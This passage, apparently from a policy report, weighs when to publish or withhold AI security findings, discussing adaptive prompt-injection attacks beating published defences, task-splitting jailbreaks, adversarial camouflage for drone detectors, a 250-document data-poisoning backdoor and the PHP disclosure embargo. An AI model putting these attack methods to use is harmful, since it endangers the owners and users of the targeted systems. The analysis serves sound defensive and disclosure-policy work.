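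It is often hard to tell whether a developer has fixed a weakness in a model. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for an AI flaw reporting system, accepts that reports from outsiders have improved security in many industries. But there is no clear line between a working model and a broken one, since the same attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A developer might reduce an attack's success rate from 30 percent to 3 percent and reasonably call that a fix, but a rival who could try a hundred times would probably still succeed. Many companies' models may also share the same weakness, and then someone has to coordinate the companies' responses.

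Musser and colleagues expected companies to keep models with known weaknesses online and try to limit the damage. They also warned that a protection developed for one version of a model may not work on another, such as a copy that a customer has retrained. This is a particular problem for militaries, because a vendor may update its public chatbot within days of a paper's publication while the retrained copy on a classified network stays unchanged. A rival can then read about the weakness before that copy is fixed. The Pentagon's rule that it must adopt new models within 30 days of release would shorten this delay if the Pentagon kept to it.

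Protections for vision models tend to be narrow. Lohn describes a defence that works against attackers who limit the average change to each pixel but fails against those who limit the largest change. But a model's owners can often counter a particular trick once they have examples of it. In RAND's radar simulation, retraining the detector on images of vehicles with reflectors restored almost all of its lost accuracy. A paper that reveals one camouflage pattern may therefore lead to a quick fix, even though the general method for calculating such patterns still works.

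### Defences that failed

Language-model defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) beat twelve published defences by choosing, for each one, the attack they thought most likely to work. Some of the attacks were automated searches, and others came from a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Two of the defences were meant to keep the model focused on the user's request, the first by marking the trusted text and the second by repeating the request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these defences, but an automated search that learned from its failures succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The human participants found 265 successful attacks against the first defence and 178 against the second.

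Other tests found smaller differences. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and others in which adaptive attacks beat all eight defences tested, with success rates above 50 percent. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measured the strongest fixed attack and the strongest adaptive attack against each of several defences. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7 percent for fixed attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones, so the average defence still stopped more than half of the adaptive attempts. On a Llama model, the rate was only 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks than for fixed ones.

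All of these attackers could see how the defended system responded. Nasr and colleagues also assumed, as is standard in security research, that attackers knew the defence's design and had plenty of computing power. A defence that failed these tests might still be useful on a closed military network, where attackers get little feedback.

Defences outside the model have done better in some tests. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, over hundreds of rounds, to try to make models reveal secrets that the researchers had given them. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only an ordinary program that checked each reply before the user saw it held, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such a program works well when the owner can specify what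 must not get out, but it couldn't easily catch an omission such as the missing bridging unit.

Developers seem to be making the models themselves more resistant. When Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, with up to 150 attempts per scenario, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in only 3 percent of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 34 percent, and Gemini 4 Argon itself in 87 percent. With up to 320 attempts, Argon's figure fell to 66 percent. Some of the improvement may come simply from Argon being more capable than the Flash versions. The experiment also can't show how much published attacks helped the developers.

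The attacker's model also made a large difference. Within 150 attempts, the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each beat Argon in only about 3 percent of scenarios, and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash never did. When Argon was used to attack itself, it succeeded in 13 percent. A rival with only those open-weight models would therefore have had much less success than one that could use Google's best model, even if both had read the same papers.

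### More papers on attack than on defence

One factor in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is how many people will look for a fix after publication, but researchers seem to prefer working on attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, collected the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy research, sorted them by hand, and found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys that allowed a comparison, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

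The first ratio depends heavily on which reviews Zhang included. Adding up the citations review by review, without removing duplicates, gives 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, or 1.40 to 1. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and only 5 on defence. Without it, the ratio falls to 1.10. Without a review of defences with mathematical guarantees, it rises to 1.92.

Among the papers in the 16 reviews, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by 2.10 to 1 in security conferences and journals, compared with 1.12 to 1 in AI conferences and journals. At the main computer vision conferences, the ratio ranged from 4.64 to 17. Armies use vision models to find targets, so the imbalance is greatest in an area where they most need defences.

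Zhang attributes the imbalance partly to the standards researchers apply. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to withstand many attacks without making the model slower or less accurate. Companies may also keep their best defences private. If so, many attack papers would be less useful to a rival than they look, and model owners would be better protected than the published defences suggest.

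One possible reply is that researchers have to discover how models fail before they can protect them. Zhang accepts this for new areas but points out that the gap persisted, and for several years widened, as the field grew. Another possible reply is that good defences exist but owners find them too expensive or awkward to install, so more defence papers wouldn't help much. Zhang partly agrees, and doesn't want researchers to write fewer attack papers. Counting papers can't show which side benefits more, because the attacks in a single paper, such as the one by Nasr and colleagues, can defeat twelve defences.

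### Hiding a defence

A model's owner can support publishing research while keeping its own protections secret. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) measured how much this kind of secrecy helps. The study looked at attackers who design altered images on a surrogate model and then use them against a target they can't query. Some of the models were "defended", which usually means their developers had trained them to resist such images. The study covered nine attack methods and 181 models, using two standard collections of photographs.

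Attackers generally did better when their surrogate matched the target, so that both were defended or both were undefended. For one attack method on ImageNet, the larger collection, the target mislabelled this share of the images:

| | Target undefended | Target defended |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an undefended surrogate | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Attacker uses a defended surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

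Fenaux and colleagues then compared two games. In one, the owner announces whether its model is defended, and the attacker chooses a surrogate afterwards (a Stackelberg game). The owner does best to defend the model, the attacker picks a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.4 percent. In the other, both sides choose at the same time without knowing the other's choice (a Nash game). The owner can then keep the attacker guessing by sometimes using an undefended model. If it does this with probability p, the attacker's two options are equally good when

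58.2p + 30.0(1 − p) = 34.8p + 36.4(1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 0.22 and an error rate of about 36.1 percent. Secrecy therefore saves the owner about a third of a percentage point.

Secrecy helped slightly in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack method and photograph collection, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine methods, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on the other collection. It helps so little because the attacker can guess the secret. In the ImageNet example, the attacker should assume a defended target about 95 percent of the time.

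The study covers only hiding whether a model is defended. An owner might gain more by hiding which defence it uses or which base model it started from. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing several different defences could work better than sometimes using none, but they didn't test this. Their results also don't settle whether to withhold research, because withholding a general finding deprives other defenders of something they need, which hiding one owner's settings doesn't.

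Their paper also gives attackers a useful tip, which is to use a defended surrogate. Earlier tests had used only undefended ones. On the smaller collection of photographs, the best attack using an undefended surrogate raised the error rate of defended models by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack using a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2 points. A competent attacker could have discovered this by experimenting on models that anyone can download, so k was probably high. Defenders who relied on the earlier tests had been badly underestimating the danger.

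## Which findings could reasonably be withheld, and how?

The findings most worth withholding are working attacks on a particular system that people rely on, and these usually need to be withheld only until the owner has fixed the flaw. General methods of attack are harder to keep from a rival, and far more defenders need to know about them. Researchers and governments have several options between publishing everything and classifying it.

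| Option | Who decides | What it costs defenders | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | The researchers | Owners get no head start | Attackers act before a fix exists |
| Tell the owner first, publish later | The researchers and the owner, who agree on a date | Users stay exposed without knowing it | Somebody leaks, or the owner keeps postponing the fix |
| Publish the result without the code | The researchers or their employer | Others can't easily check the result or test their own systems | Somebody rebuilds the code from the paper |
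| Share with a vetted group | Whoever runs the group | Defenders outside it learn nothing | A member leaks or acts alone |
| Keep findings on a named system secret | The system's owner | Makers of similar systems may repeat the mistake | A rival finds the flaw independently or steals the report |
| Classify the research | A government | Only people with a clearance can work on a fix | Officials leave the flaw unfixed, perhaps because they want to exploit it elsewhere |

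People often combine these. Souly and colleagues, for example, published their 250-document result but kept the code.

### An embargo that leaked

Software researchers normally tell the owner about a flaw before anyone else. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) advises keeping a flaw's details private until a fixed version exists and users can protect themselves. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. The foundation was already keeping a very serious secret when it published this advice on 19 August.

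Eight days earlier, a researcher at the security firm Calif had reported a way to take control of PHP servers without logging in. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nearly 100 vendors eventually joined the embargo, an agreement to keep the fault secret until they could all release the fix together.

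The secret lasted about ten weeks. Poireault (2026) reports in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that on 20 October a user of the forum Hacker News posted the identifiers of two flaws. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack. Greig (2026) writes in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the video kept circulating after Calif deleted it and helped others to work on attacks. The foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. At 07:41 that morning Chainguard, one of the vendors, published fixed software on its own, so anyone could compare it with the old version to locate the flaw.

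Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that other vendors had confirmed successful attacks. A foundation board member replied that they had seen only attempts. Barnes (2026) sides with the foundation in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, arguing that no embargo could last under Lorenc's standard because someone is always probing. Arghire (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches, in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*.

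Lorenc gave another reason that matters more for AI. He said a researcher told Chainguard on 16 October that something was coming in PHP, and that Chainguard found the flaw that night with its own tools, a leading AI model and a basic prompt. If so, a hint about where to look was nearly as useful as the details. Announcing that a particular drone has a weakness, without saying what it is, may give a rival a similar hint.

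The embargo still largely worked. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, reports that defenders largely averted a wave of mass hacks. But Greig cites an estimate that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive a patch, many of them because they run versions that PHP's developers no longer maintain. The end of the embargo exposed those systems to attackers without providing a fix.

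A smaller group leaks less easily. Suppose that each member has a 2 percent chance of leaking, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among n members is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each member of an embargo independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking a finding, the chance of at least one leak is about 15 percent with eight members, the number of AI vendors cleared for the Pentagon's most highly classified networks. With 100 members, it is 87 percent. A weakness in one targeting model might involve only the owner and one contractor, but a prompt injection that works on most language models would affect thousands of companies, and no embargo could include them all.

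### Chinese companies and the two-day rule

Some AI weaknesses affect both American and Chinese models, so a group working on a fix might want members from both countries. Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their software and hardware products to its industry ministry within two days of learning about them. The same rules bar people from sharing information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

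A Chinese researcher may therefore warn an American company about its own product, but can't freely share the details with an international group. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. An Alibaba engineer had reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, to the American foundation that maintains the software, but the company had not promptly told the ministry.

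If a Chinese company that sells products containing PHP had joined the embargo at the start, Chinese officials could have known about the flaw for about ten weeks before the patch. No account of the PHP case reports that this happened. Anyone organising a similar group for AI flaws would have to either exclude Chinese companies, which would leave their users exposed, or assume that the Chinese state will soon learn whatever the group knows. Excluding these companies would also hurt people outside China who use their open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.

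It is unclear how far the rule covers weaknesses that a model has learned. Any American reporting rule would face the same difficulty, because people don't agree on what counts as a flaw in a model. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person wearing sunglasses, which make facial recognition harder. The person may be trying to defeat the system or may be wearing them because it is sunny.

### The encryption flaws of December 2026

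The closest precedent for withholding an entire finding comes from cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

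Anthropic had been much more open a few months earlier. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, whereas the findings the company withheld concerned a target the whole internet depended on. Deciding what to publish by whether people depend on the target is sensible, and the same test would suit AI flaws.

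The US government reportedly wanted some research stopped as well as kept secret. In *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, Faisal (2026) relays a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. As of 4 December, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused, and that one fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

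Pausing research goes further than withholding findings, because it also keeps defenders from learning about the flaw. The companies' joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This case partly supports her argument, since two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. But it doesn't show how long a rival with weaker models would take, and a delay is useful if owners of vulnerable systems act during it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their vulnerable encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

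Secrecy also made the warning hard to interpret. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat, but in a joint statement issued the same day, it and two other agencies reported no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to the Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. A ministry that announced an unspecified flaw in its targeting software could expect similar confusion among its own officers and allies.

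Withholding an attack method hurts defenders more in AI than in cryptography, because cryptography has replacements ready. The newer standards rest on different mathematics, so a bank can switch to them without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. No available kind of language model is immune to prompt injection, so the owner of an AI assistant has to know roughly how the attacks work in order to filter documents or limit what the assistant may do.

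A flaw in one model may also disappear sooner than a mathematical weakness in an algorithm, which remains for as long as anyone uses the algorithm. Musser and colleagues point out that weaknesses in frequently retrained models can be short-lived. An owner may need to keep a specific attack secret for only a few months, until the next version arrives, provided someone checks whether the attack still works on it.

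### Keeping the code back

Publishing a result without its code warns model owners but leaves attackers to do some of the work themselves. AI agents have made that work easy for jailbreaks, but it is still substantial for attacks that need special materials, a large training run or access to a closed model.

When details are withheld, defenders may have to take the result on trust. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the code and seeing whether it recovers keys. The AES result, a subtler improvement in speed, is much harder to check. Attacks on models are often easy to check too. A company that receives a working prompt injection can try it on its own assistant in a minute, whereas a published success rate may depend on a lenient judge.

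AI companies publish a lot about each other's weaknesses, but they usually report results without releasing a complete set of working attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models in summer 2025, and both posted their findings that August, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated abuse tests than OpenAI's o3. Customers learned from this which models needed extra protection, while attackers gained little beyond a reason to start with GPT-4o.

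Companies also limit some access to vetted groups. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would at first limit the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). The PHP audit came out of a similar arrangement, in which open-source projects got access to restricted OpenAI models (Krazit, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, 2026). Such access helps the projects the company selects, but a small ministry or university that isn't selected has to manage with weaker tools.

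### The argument over interpretability papers

Interpretability researchers have debated for years whether to publish their findings, mostly because some fear that understanding models will help developers build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to control them. Sabotage has not been the main concern. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023) that the question has no general answer. They wanted researchers to weigh how much a finding would help to align models (make them behave as intended) against how much it would help to make them more capable.

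They wrote their post partly because of H3, a language-model design that appeared to have benefited from interpretability work. In a later comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Chan wrote that other researchers had also credited interpretability with improvements, but that he knew of none that had lasted in leading models. He still didn't want people to publish everything, because a single real improvement could have a very large effect. In a reply to the 2023 post, one commenter doubted that interpretability needs special caution, since the same worry applies to any research that might make models more capable.

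*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives a more favorable account of the field's record. It says that years of studying attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, have led to many fundamental improvements. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because the essay counts informal analysis by model builders as interpretability.

If the concern is counter-AI operations, there is more reason to publish general methods than to withhold them, because they help defenders more than outsiders who lack the model's weights. Withholding them would mainly protect a country's lead in building AI, which is a separate aim that needs its own justification. If a company finds inputs that reliably mislead its own closed model, it can keep the inputs private and still publish how it found them.

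### Four tests applied to five findings

Four questions help in deciding whether to withhold a finding. Is it specific to a system in use? Can the rival reach that system? Does the rival probably know about the flaw already? Can the system's owner fix the flaw? The five findings in the table are real except for the drone pattern, which is invented.

| Finding | Specific to a system in use? | Can the rival reach it? | Does the rival know? | Can the owner fix it? | Sensible treatment |
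|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: splitting a malicious job into small requests | No | Yes, with an account | Yes, an Iranian malware developer did it | Partly, by monitoring across sessions | Publish |
| Prompt injection: 44 texts that beat Claude Opus 4.5 and often worked on other models | Yes, to several commercial models | Yes, by planting a document | Probably not these texts | Partly, with training and filters | Give the texts to the companies, publish the success rates |
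| Adversarial example: a pattern that hides trucks from one army's drone | Yes | Yes, by painting its trucks | Probably not | Yes, by retraining the detector | Keep secret until every drone has the fix |
| Data poisoning: 250 documents can plant a simple backdoor | No | Perhaps, through public web pages | Partly, since it could already plant far more | Partly, by filtering data | Publish |
| Interpretability: jailbreaks designed on an open-weight base also work on retrained versions | No | Only if it knows the base and can get text into the system | Partly, since attacks often transfer between related models | Partly, by hiding the base and checking outputs | Publish the method, withhold attacks built for a military system |

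There is a good case for withholding a finding if it is specific to a system that a rival can reach and the rival probably doesn't already know it. How long to withhold it depends mostly on the prospect of a fix. Any judgment about what the rival knows or whether the owner will fix the system is a guess, as it is in the simple model of when publication lowers risk.

The drone pattern is the easiest case to decide. Few people need to know about it, and they all work for the army or its suppliers. Publishing it would give the enemy a paint scheme that could fool the detector. The army should still tell other manufacturers whose detectors may have the same weakness, even though each disclosure makes a leak more likely.

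Withholding the 44 injections is harder to justify. Many companies need the texts to test their own products, and a rival could probably produce similar ones with a capable model of its own. Withholding them would therefore delay a rival only briefly, perhaps until the companies had trained their next models.

The 250-document result was worth publishing even though model owners can't completely fix the flaw, because buyers who read it can ask vendors how they screen their training data. Keeping it secret would have helped only the developers who were told about it.

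The table omits the hardest case, in which a rival can reach a military system but doesn't know about a specific flaw in it, and the owner can't fix the flaw. Secrecy might have to last as long as the system does. The owner should also stop using the system for any decision where the flaw could kill someone, because the rival may find the flaw without giving any sign.

### Objections to withholding anything

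The strongest objection to secrecy is that it also protects careless owners. A PHP developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, but the security team couldn't agree on a remedy, and work stalled repeatedly. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure". Outsiders who might have pressed for a fix didn't know one was needed. In the team's defence, nobody had yet found a way to exploit the flaw, so it looked less urgent than it was, and an early announcement might have prompted an attacker to find one. A military programme could postpone an expensive repair even more easily, because a classified flaw causes no public embarrassment.

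Outside researchers also catch mistakes. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that each was partly right, but that their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. If either group had kept its work private, it might not have learned that its answer was incomplete. A defence ministry in that position might spend a year repairing the wrong part of a model.

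Restrictions may also discourage people from doing the research at all. Academics build careers on publications, so a doctoral student who might need a government's permission to publish has a good reason to choose another subject. Research on defence would suffer heavily, because nobody can test a protection without attacking it. This is a strong objection to screening all papers on attacks, but a much weaker one to secrecy about a particular drone, which most academics could never have examined anyway.

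Finally, a collection of secret flaws is worth stealing. Officials worried that China could take the encryption research from the companies that produced it. A spy who stole a central archive of working attacks on American military AI would not have to find them one by one, and the owners of the AI systems might keep trusting them for months.

Deadlines would answer some of these objections. Researchers who warn a software company about a flaw usually set a publication date, which gives the company a reason to fix it quickly. A ministry could similarly give each secret finding an expiry date, after which the details go to other manufacturers, or to the public once the system has left service. An official outside the programme would have to approve any extension, so that the people responsible for the flaw couldn't hide it indefinitely.
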